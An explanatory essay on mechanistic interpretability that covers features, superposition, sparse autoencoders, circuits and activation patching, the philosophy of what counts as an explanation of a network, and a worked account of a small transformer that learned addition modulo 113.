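# What mechanistic interpretability should explain, and whether reverse-engineering can explain it

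## Features, circuits and experiments on a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. A neural network is a program that consists almost entirely of arithmetic. It takes in a text or a picture as numbers, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and produces an answer. Anyone who has a copy of the network can print every number in it, but reading them reveals about as much about what the network does as reading the raw bytes of a compiled program reveals about that program. Researchers try to turn the numbers into an account that a person can follow. The most demanding version of this work is reverse-engineering, which means recovering the algorithm that the network carries out.

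### Weights, activations and training

A neuron is the smallest working part of the network. It takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. One common choice, ReLU, keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a neuron has the weights 2, −1 and 3 and a bias of −0.5. For the inputs 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.2, and the output is 1.2. For the inputs 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the total is −0.6, and the output is 0. The weights are the same both times, but the output, which researchers call the neuron's activation, changes with the input. A layer has many neurons side by side, so its activations form a list of numbers, or vector. This vector can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

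A network's weights start out random. A training procedure runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the answers are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, many times over. Engineers write this procedure and choose the data, but nothing in the procedure refers to how the network gets its answers. Two sets of weights with the same error count as equally good, even if one amounts to a general rule and the other to a collection of shortcuts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that developers don't need to understand the learned mechanisms to build a capable system, and in almost all cases don't understand them.

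### The parts of a transformer

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, and so are most of the networks that interpretability researchers now study. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding, a table of learned vectors, supplies one vector for each token. From there on every position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, and each later component computes an update and adds it on. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, the result is a plain sum:

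final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It multiplies the running vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then scores the query at the current position against the keys at this and earlier positions, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. A fourth learned matrix converts the mixture into the head's update. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer consists of neurons like the one above and works on each position separately. It usually maps the vector to many more neurons than the vector has entries, then back to the original size.

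The last step is the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If "Rome", "Paris" and "Milan" were the only candidates, logits of 3, 1 and 0 would become roughly 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Because the updates add up, a researcher can estimate how much one attention head's update alone contributed to the logit for "Rome", which is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to this kind of analysis.

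### Features and superposition

An explanation needs units, and single neurons were an obvious first guess. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 and found many neurons whose role a person can name. Some detect curves at a particular orientation, and the evidence for these was unusually thorough. Images optimised to excite such a neuron showed curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They could also imitate the detectors closely by setting weights by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism.

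They proposed the feature as the unit, meaning a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations. In a layer of two neurons, for example, a feature might have the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are 2 and 1, the strength of the feature is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A neuron with a single meaning is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis. Usage varies. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal effect on behaviour, but they don't require it to be a direction, since some representations appear to be curved or otherwise non-linear.

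Directions matter because many neurons have no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They undermine a neuron-by-neuron reading of the weights because, as Olah and colleagues point out, a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible connections.

Their suggested cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features share them. For example, a layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features along directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, a measurement along its own direction gives 1, and a measurement along each of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. If two are present together at that strength,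 each measures 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme starts to fail. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together, and a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many almost perpendicular directions. It remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite a demonstration that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own.

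### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap like this, one would like a tool that pulls them apart again. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations from one place in the main network. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths. A vector of 1,000 numbers might give 8,000 candidate features. The second half, the decoder, holds one direction for each candidate, multiplies it by its strength, and adds everything up to rebuild the original vector. In the standard version, training minimises

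squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

where λ sets the price of using features. The price pushes most strengths to zero, so that each activation comes out as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Left alone, the autoencoder could dodge the price with tiny strengths and very long directions, and designers therefore fix the length of each direction at one. The penalty also has a side effect: it shrinks the strengths of features that are plainly present. Some later versions drop it and simply keep the *k* largest strengths. To find out what an entry stands for, researchers (or, increasingly, language models) look through the texts on which it is strongest and write a label.

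Sparse autoencoders have produced millions of labelled features from large models. They are trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few features at a time, which doesn't ensure that the model itself uses those features. Barez and colleagues list several problems. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of features may never activate. A feature for words that start with S may stay off for "short", because a narrower feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, and this is the problem that most challenges the idea that a network has a single set of features.

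### Circuits

A list of features doesn't show how the network computes one feature from another. Researchers describe this computation using circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In Olah and colleagues' original definition, the components were features and the connections were the weights between them. Later work also builds circuits from whole attention heads and MLP layers.

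OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes one that is small enough to set out in full. The task comes from the programming language Python, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit works as follows:

1. One number in the residual stream marks single quotation marks and another marks double ones.
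2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer convert these into a signal for "any quotation mark" and a signal for "single or double".
3. An attention operation in layer 10 skips the text in between, picks out the opening mark and copies its type to the final position.
4. The model predicts the mark that matches.

The circuit still did the task without the rest of the model, but the model failed when the researchers removed only the circuit's few connections.

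This is among the best results of its kind, but the model was trained to be easier to interpret, with the great majority of its weights forced to be zero. OpenAI says that its sparse models are much smaller than frontier models and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained. Barez and colleagues say that in practice a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

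### Probing, ablation and patching

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Probing is an observational method in which a researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from the network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe does well on new examples, the information is present in the activations. The network may not use it, however, since it may be left over from earlier processing and ignored by later layers. A powerful probe can also learn to compute the property itself. The standard check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 on the random ones, the result is only weak evidence that the activations encode the property. Some researchers also intervene by deleting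 the probe's direction from the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

In ablation, the bluntest intervention, the researcher overwrites a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measures the effect on performance. A drop shows that the component mattered, but may not show what it contributed, because activations carry many facts at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations reflect that the text is English, that it concerns a particular landmark, and that it states a location, and an ablation can disrupt any of this information.

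Activation patching isolates one of them. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the output of one MLP layer with the saved version. If "Rome" normally leads "Paris" by 4 logits and the patch cuts the lead to 1, the layer carries information about which landmark is in question, because the prompts are otherwise identical. Repeating this for every layer shows where that information matters. The method detects only what differs between the prompts, so a component that registers "the answer should be a place" would not show up.

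The direction of the patch matters too. Putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests whether a component is necessary for the answer "Rome", while putting Colosseum activations into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose components A and B feed a third, C. If C needs both, breaking A alone loses the answer "Rome", but restoring A alone does not recover it. If C needs only one of them, restoring A recovers the answer, but breaking A has no effect. So a researcher who runs only one kind of patch will, in one of these two cases, wrongly conclude that A and B play no part.

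Real models contain components that can substitute for one another. When researchers ablate certain attention heads in language models, backup heads that were previously idle take over part of their function. In one measurement, the backup heads compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the ablated heads looked far less important than they were.

Better technique would not remove every such conflict. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching any one of several components can flip a decision that no single ablation flips. Suppose the model answers "no" whenever a total is negative, and two components each contribute −0.5. Ablating one leaves −0.5, which is still "no". Replacing one contribution with the +1 that the same component supplies on a different input gives +0.5, which is "yes". The effect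 of ablation depends on a component's contribution on the current input, while the effect of patching depends on how much that contribution differs between two inputs, and in general neither quantity determines the other. Stricter tests, such as causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that a proposed explanation treats as interchangeable, still rely on patching, and they share its limitation of covering only the inputs tested.

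### Where the name comes from

According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Strictly, the phrase covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, but many people now use it for any study of a network's internals. It also names a community. Many of its members came to the subject out of concern about AI risk and published on forums such as LessWrong, and established researchers in language processing complained that they were reinventing existing methods such as probing. The community has since divided into two camps, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes as an ambitious one that hopes for a full explanatory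 theory and a pragmatic one that mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases.

More patching experiments will not settle that disagreement, because each one yields a fact about some component on some set of inputs, and people who accept all the same facts can still disagree about whether those facts explain the network. What should an explanation of a trained network deliver, and how would anyone know it was right?

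## What kinds of explanation a trained network admits

Take a network small enough to write out in full. It receives two whole numbers from 0 to 9, x and y, and training has left it with two ReLU neurons:

first neuron = ReLU(2x + y)

second neuron = ReLU(y)

output = ½ × first neuron + ½ × second neuron

For inputs 3 and 4, the neurons give 10 and 4, and the output is 5 + 2 = 7. This toy network adds, and a person who asks how it works could want any of five kinds of explanation.

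A small network that adds two numbers can be explained in five ways. The first is its behaviour: 3 and 4 give 7, 9 and 9 give 18, and so on for a hundred pairs. The second is the function it computes, x + y, which also covers untested pairs. The third is the algorithm, which doubles the first number, adds the second twice, and halves the result. A different network that had memorised the hundred answers would behave identically on those pairs, and only looking inside it or testing a new pair, such as 12 and 5, would reveal the difference. The fourth is the implementation, which is the set of weights: 2 and 1 into the first neuron, 0 and 1 into the second, and ½ and ½ into the output. The fifth is the training history, which consists of the examples and the learning rule that produced those weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that,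 for now, people understand networks best through their training history, because the training code is short and familiar.

### Marr's three levels

The usual scheme for sorting such explanations comes from the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), who illustrated it with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as Arabic numerals and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical device. A child who adds on paper by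 carrying digits may be using the same algorithm as the register, with a different physical implementation.

Trained networks fit this scheme less neatly than cash registers do, partly because it is harder to say why they compute what they do. This "why" is the half of the computational level that ties a computation to the demands of the machine's surroundings, and Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, complain that philosophers have neglected it. An engineer decided that the register should add, but engineers choose a network's function only indirectly, by setting a training objective. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, start their computational-level analysis from that objective, which can be used to predict behaviour. For example, a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct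 answer is a common piece of text, even where commonness ought to be irrelevant. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29. A gap of this kind can be predicted without examining the model's internals. But the objective doesn't determine what a network computes on inputs outside its training data, as the adder and its memorising counterpart show.

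The border between algorithm and implementation is harder to draw. Ku and colleagues put circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, by analogy with neuroscience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve that level for matrix multiplications and the chips that run them, and place the field's aims at a higher level. The toy adder shows how both views can be reasonable, since its weight of 2 is both a stored number and a step in the procedure ("double the first number"). An earlier version of the scheme may suit networks better. Marr's (1976) working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels, including one between the algorithm and the hardware for mechanisms such as adders and memories, where neurons and attention heads would fit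 well.

Authors also differ in what they apply the levels to, so readers need to check. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) analysed a network that learns to act for reward, and by "algorithm" they meant the one that trains the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues for applying the levels to the trained model instead, which is the usage that matters here.

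### Mechanisms and interventions

Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* takes its account of mechanistic explanation from the philosophers of science Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. In 2000 they defined a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that they produce a phenomenon between starting and finishing conditions. Craver's diagram of a mechanism shows what the whole system does at the top and what its parts do underneath. Any part may itself be a mechanism with smaller parts, and a discipline stops subdividing when it reaches parts it considers unproblematic. In the adder, the phenomenon is addition, the entities are two neurons and their connections, and the activities are multiplying, summing and setting negative values to zero.

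Such an account should also support intervention, meaning that someone who knows the mechanism can predict what would happen if a part changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the philosopher James Woodward, among others. Suppose a researcher gives the adder 3 and 4 but overwrites the second neuron with its value from a run on 3 and 6. The mechanism implies an output of 10/2 + 6/2 = 8. This is not the correct sum for either pair, and knowing only that the network adds would not be enough to predict it.

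Rabiza applies the account to image classifiers, where the entities include neurons, filters and circuits. Detectors for simple oriented patterns feed detectors for short lines, which feed detectors for curves. Rabiza also asks whether neurons that exist only in software count as parts, and assumes that they are abstractions of the underlying hardware, so that the parts are ultimately physical. This is not quite satisfying, because a copy of the network on different chips has the same neurons but different physical parts. It seems better to count something as a part if intervening on it has stable effects on the computation.

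Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, justify this effort by distinguishing between explaining one output and explaining how a system works in general. Most explainable AI tools explain single outputs. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear model around a decision to show which inputs mattered most. Counterfactual methods find a change to the input that would have reversed a decision, which is useful to someone refused a loan. Applied to the adder at 3 and 4, either tool would show that raising an input by one raises the output by one. It would show the same for the memorising network, even though that network has no answer for 12 and 5.

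Kästner and Crook argue that no number of such results is enough to know how a system will treat new inputs. They recommend working as biologists do: break a task into subtasks (decomposition), find the part that does each one (localisation), and build the system back up from the parts (recomposition). Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When an apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classified it as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it mattered but not why. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to text, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable. The example is good but modest, because the neurons show that a written word can mislead the model, but researchers still have to test how often it does.

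### Whether a network contains its explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that a trained network already contains implicit explanations of its behaviour and that researchers can extract them. This is a stronger claim than a biologist's assumption that a cell has a mechanism to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that handles new inputs well must have absorbed regularities from its training data, and that these regularities leave structure inside it, in the form of computations over learned representations. These computations lead from input to output, so they are the reason for the output. They call an idealised account of these computations the ur-explanation.

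Researchers can therefore aim for *explanatory faithfulness*, which is how closely the intermediate values an explanation implies at each layer match the network's own activations. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker, since it requires only that the outputs agree. For example, the claim that the toy adder looks up memorised answers is false, but it is behaviourally faithful because it implies the same outputs as the adder on all hundred pairs.

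Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the opening premise holds only for some networks, since a model may have memorised its answers or rely on a collection of crude heuristics. Structure also need not be readable; they observe that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) likewise says that a description shorter than the full list of weights and activations probably exists, but that a satisfying one is not guaranteed.

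The step from computation to explanation is weaker. For any input, one can print a complete trace of the network's arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this trace is a formal proof of the output but illuminates almost nothing. Yet it matches every activation, so by their definition it is perfectly faithful. To turn the trace into a useful explanation, someone has to decide which quantities to name. Read neuron by neuron, the adder's middle layer holds 2x + y and y. But half the difference between the neurons is x, and half their sum is x + y, so it is equally accurate to say that the layer holds the two inputs, or that it holds the first input and the finished answer. All three descriptions correctly predict the result of every possible intervention on the layer, so no such experiment could distinguish them. An experiment could, however, quickly refute the look-up story. The network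 determines what would happen under each intervention, which rules out many explanations, but the interpreter chooses the vocabulary and the level of detail.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They call explanations theory-laden, because tools such as sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that features are sparse and linear, and value-laden, because the precision needed depends on the purpose. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Without that choice, "closely match" in their definition has no fixed meaning.

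They nevertheless hold that the ur-explanation is unique. They support this with the "no miracles" argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons, on which a theory's successful predictions would be a miracle if it were far from the truth. They first argue that a network's success on new data is a reason to think that its representations correspond to things in the world. They then argue that a researcher's success in predicting activations at every layer, and under intervention, is a reason to think that the explanation corresponds to the network. CLIP is a problem for the first argument, because it was successful even though it had neurons that mixed what a picture shows with what is written in it. The second argument is better, since a false account has many chances to fail. But it still doesn't show that the explanation is unique, because all three descriptions of the adder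 would pass the same test.

### Dividing a network into parts

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has a single correct division into parts, which they call the One True Decomposition. Biologists explain mechanisms at several levels, from molecules and cells to organisms and ecosystems. In sparse autoencoders, a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones. Researchers tend to treat this as a defect, which assumes there is one true list of features to find. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, so the best decomposition for detecting deception may not be the best for understanding generalisation.

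This is persuasive where the rival accounts can be translated into one another, as with the adder, or where they differ only in level of detail. Pluralism helps less where the accounts conflict, because contradictory accounts can't both be true. In *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion to their first paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two research teams that gave inconsistent explanations of the same model on an algorithmic task.

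Some of the confusion about parts comes from the word "feature". Williams and colleagues note that it sometimes means a thing inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes the property that thing represents. Philosophers call the thing the vehicle and the property the content. In the adder, the second neuron is a vehicle and the number y is its content. Which contents a model represents and which vehicles carry them are separate questions that need separate evidence.

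They also object to setting mechanism against behaviour. Patterns of failure are evidence about which algorithm a network uses, even though many algorithms can produce the same answers. A network that adds by carrying digits might make more mistakes on 38 + 47 than on 31 + 42, which requires no carrying, but there is no reason to expect that difference from a look-up table.

### A definition of the field

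Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on its explanations. The explanations must be model-level, which means they cover the network but not the software around it, such as token sampling or tool use. They must be ontic, referring only to entities that really exist in the model. They must be causal-mechanistic, giving an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. They must also be falsifiable, so that a test could contradict their predictions.

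The model-level condition excludes reading a model's written chain of thought, and the causal-mechanistic condition excludes a bare correlation between an activation and a concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the restriction to models is a limitation, because people deal with whole systems, and a group of interacting agents may behave in ways that no analysis of a single network explains.

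The ontic condition is hard to apply because there is no direct test of whether a feature is real. Three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when an activation represents a property can serve as a substitute: the activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. The adder's second neuron carries y, and zeroing it makes the sum wrong. Overwriting it with a 6 made it misrepresent y, but this shifted the output only halfway (to 8 instead of 9) because the first neuron also carries y.

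A strict requirement that the chain have no gaps would disqualify some published work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some explanations noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation. In the companion paper, they gave sparse autoencoders only a middling grade on this requirement, which they consider essential. The definition is more useful as a statement of the field's aim than as a test of who belongs to it.

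### Explanatory virtues

A trace can be perfectly faithful and still useless, so explanations must be judged on more than faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

The Bayesian virtues begin with accuracy, the probability that an explanation E gives to the data. A less familiar one is co-explanation, which measures how far E ties separate observations together:

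co-explanation = log [ P(all observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ]

Suppose that, given E, a network is equally likely to always add or always multiply. The probability that it returns 7 for 3 and 4 is then ½, and so is the probability that it returns 9 for 4 and 5. The probability of both is also ½, not ¼, because both would follow from the same fact, that the network adds. The co-explanation is therefore log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit.

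They take consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness from Thomas Kuhn. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on data that nobody had when it was framed. Simplicity is harder to define, because one can count the entities, measure the length of the description, or look for the shortest program that generates it. Ordinary sparse autoencoders favour few active features. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and others treated explanation as compression and minimised description length instead, which avoided unwanted feature splitting.

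David Deutsch requires an explanation to be hard to vary, so that nobody can patch it to fit whatever turns up. *Evaluating Explanations* formalizes this as a local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity, where no small edit increases log accuracy by more than it increases complexity. This doesn't quite capture the idea. If complexity is the length of the explanation as written, a correct table of a hundred sums is also a local maximum, because changing any single entry makes it worse, even though a table is easy to patch entry by entry. The rule x + y is better than the table only when we compare their lengths directly.

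The last virtue, from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, is appeal to general laws, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi find current methods weakest. Researchers usually describe circuits one at a time, even when two tasks share components, and few principles predict which circuits a network will have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to naming beetles without learning how they evolved. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* similarly judges that the field is still largely qualitative and has put describing mechanisms ahead of explaining why they form. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about performance, get the best grades. The grades are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgement, and Jaburi has helped to develop compact proofs.

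### Explanatory Optimism

All of this assumes that people can understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The risk is that a model may use what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to its computation but which nobody can translate into human terms.

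They acknowledge that they offer no argument that the principle is true. No one can test it yet either, because they leave "explanatory complexity class" for others to define. But they insist that the field depends on at least the weak form. That is right for anyone who wants to explain a whole model, but less clear for someone looking for one dangerous mechanism, who needs to understand that mechanism even if much of the model's other computation remains unintelligible.

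For now, the evidence has to come from studies of particular networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of an explanation that is faithful in their demanding sense is Neel Nanda and colleagues' account of a small transformer that learned modular addition.

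## A network explained in detail: addition modulo 113

A twelve-hour clock adds modulo 12. Five hours after nine o'clock it shows two, because the count starts again after twelve. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add the numbers 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 50 + 80 is 17, since 130 exceeds 113 by 17. They worked out how one of the networks computed its answers and wrote the method as formulas they could check against the weights. Neel Nanda, who did most of the analysis, told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, that it took a week and a half of studying the weights to see the method and another week or two to refine it.

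The study became the field's showcase, but its conditions were unusually favourable. The network was tiny, the task was exactly defined, and there were few enough possible inputs for the researchers to test them all.

### The task and the network

Each input is three tokens, the numbers *a* and *b* and an equals sign. The network produces 113 logits at the equals sign, one for each candidate answer *c*. It has a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, and its residual stream is a vector of 128 numbers. The researchers left out the rescaling that larger transformers apply between layers, and this keeps the algebra simple.

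There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. They used the usual loss for such tasks, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, and certainty about the right one gives zero. They trained with AdamW and a weight decay of 1, so every update also shrank each weight slightly. A weight therefore stays large only if its size helps to reduce the loss.

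Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. Its test loss was higher than uniform guessing would give, since nothing in training had rewarded it for being unsure about unfamiliar pairs. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100 per cent, although it had received no new data. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI had reported this late jump from memorising to generalising in 2022 and named it grokking. Nanda reverse-engineered the network to explain it.

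### Addition by rotation

The network turns each number *a* into the angle *wa* on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 1/113 of a turn apart. At frequency 14, they are 14/113 of a turn apart, or about 44.6 degrees, and counting from 0 to 112 goes round the circle almost 14 times. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network needs no separate step for the "modulo 113", because adding 113 to a number adds only whole turns to its angle.

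A network has no protractor, so it handles an angle through its cosine and sine. The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). This is easier than it sounds, because training only has to fill in 113 values of each wave and never has to learn the sine function in general.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values according to the school identities for the sum of two angles:

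   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. For every candidate *c*, the output weights rotate the result backwards by the angle *wc*:

   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

This equals 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the rotations cancel, and less than 1 otherwise.
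4. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds the results to get the logit for *c*.

Only step 2 is hard for a network, because it has to multiply two quantities that both change with the input. In step 3, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are the same for every input, so the weights can store them, and the step is an ordinary weighted sum. Nanda and colleagues called the method Fourier multiplication; later researchers renamed it the Clock algorithm, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

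The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 50 + 80 at frequency 14. The number 50 becomes an angle of 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.34 and sine 0.94. The number 80 becomes −31.9 degrees, with cosine 0.85 and sine −0.53. The identities give

cosine of the sum = 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79

sine of the sum = 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.62

which belong to an angle of 38.2 degrees. That is exactly where 17 sits at this frequency, so 17 scores 1. Its neighbour 18 sits 44.6 degrees further on and scores 0.712.

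The table gives the scores of four candidates at all five frequencies, with equal weight on each. (The real network gives frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times the weight of the others.)

| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
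| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The row for 25 shows why one frequency would be a poor basis for an answer. The number 25 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as 17. Every other frequency has the same problem. Because 113 is prime, each frequency puts the 113 numbers on the same evenly spaced points in a different order, so two wrong answers are always next to the correct one and score only about 0.0015 less. But the neighbours change with the frequency. At frequency 35, the number 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. The waves all peak together only at the right answer, and in their sum the best wrong answers, 1 and 33, reach just 2.59.

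This matters because the differences between logits determine the probabilities. For 17 to be a million times as probable as the runner-up, its logit must be 13.8 higher. With one frequency, the network would have to multiply its cosines by about 9,000 to produce that gap. With five, a factor of about 6 is enough. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so we would expect the network to use several frequencies.

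### Checking the formula against the network

A lookup table would give the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues needed evidence from inside the network. They offered four lines of evidence, each closer to a test of their explanation than the last.

They first looked for periodicity. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. An embedding with arbitrary values would need all 56. The trained embedding had sizeable components at only six, and later parts of the network used five of them. One attention head's pattern repeated at frequency 35, and one neuron's activations repeated at frequency 42, both of which were among the frequencies in the embedding. As a function of both inputs, the logits had just 20 sizeable components, all products of waves at the five key frequencies.

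The output weights provide more specific evidence. Almost everything that reaches the logits comes from the MLP's neurons through two matrices, which the researchers multiplied into one table of 113 × 512 weights. If the network uses the algorithm, this table should contain only ten patterns across the candidates *c*, a cosine and a sine at each of the five frequencies. An approximation built from those ten patterns missed the real table by less than 0.55 per cent of its size, so the table has a rank of about 10.

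Each pattern goes with a direction in the space of neuron activations, and the algorithm predicts what a measurement along that direction should give. For the one that feeds cos(*wc*) at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

or roughly 44.1 cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)). The identity demands coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and training had produced them to within about 2 per cent. Across the ten directions, a single wave of the predicted kind explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance. This is probably the best evidence in the study, because a wrong theory would have no reason to get ten such pairs of coefficients right.

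The third line of evidence concerns single components. For 433 of the 512 neurons, more than 85 per cent of the variance came from a mixture of a constant, waves in *a*, waves in *b*, and products of those waves, all at one frequency. The neurons fell into clusters, one for each frequency. The cluster for frequency 14, for example, had 44 neurons, and their output weights contained practically no other frequency.

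Attention does some of the multiplying. The share of attention that a head gives to *a* is about one half, plus a wave in *a*, minus the same wave in *b*. The head multiplies that share by values that are also waves, which yields products such as cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*). Two of the four heads work this way. The attention patterns of the other two sum to a constant, so together they only strengthen the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues guess that these two heads make up for an embedding that weight decay keeps small.

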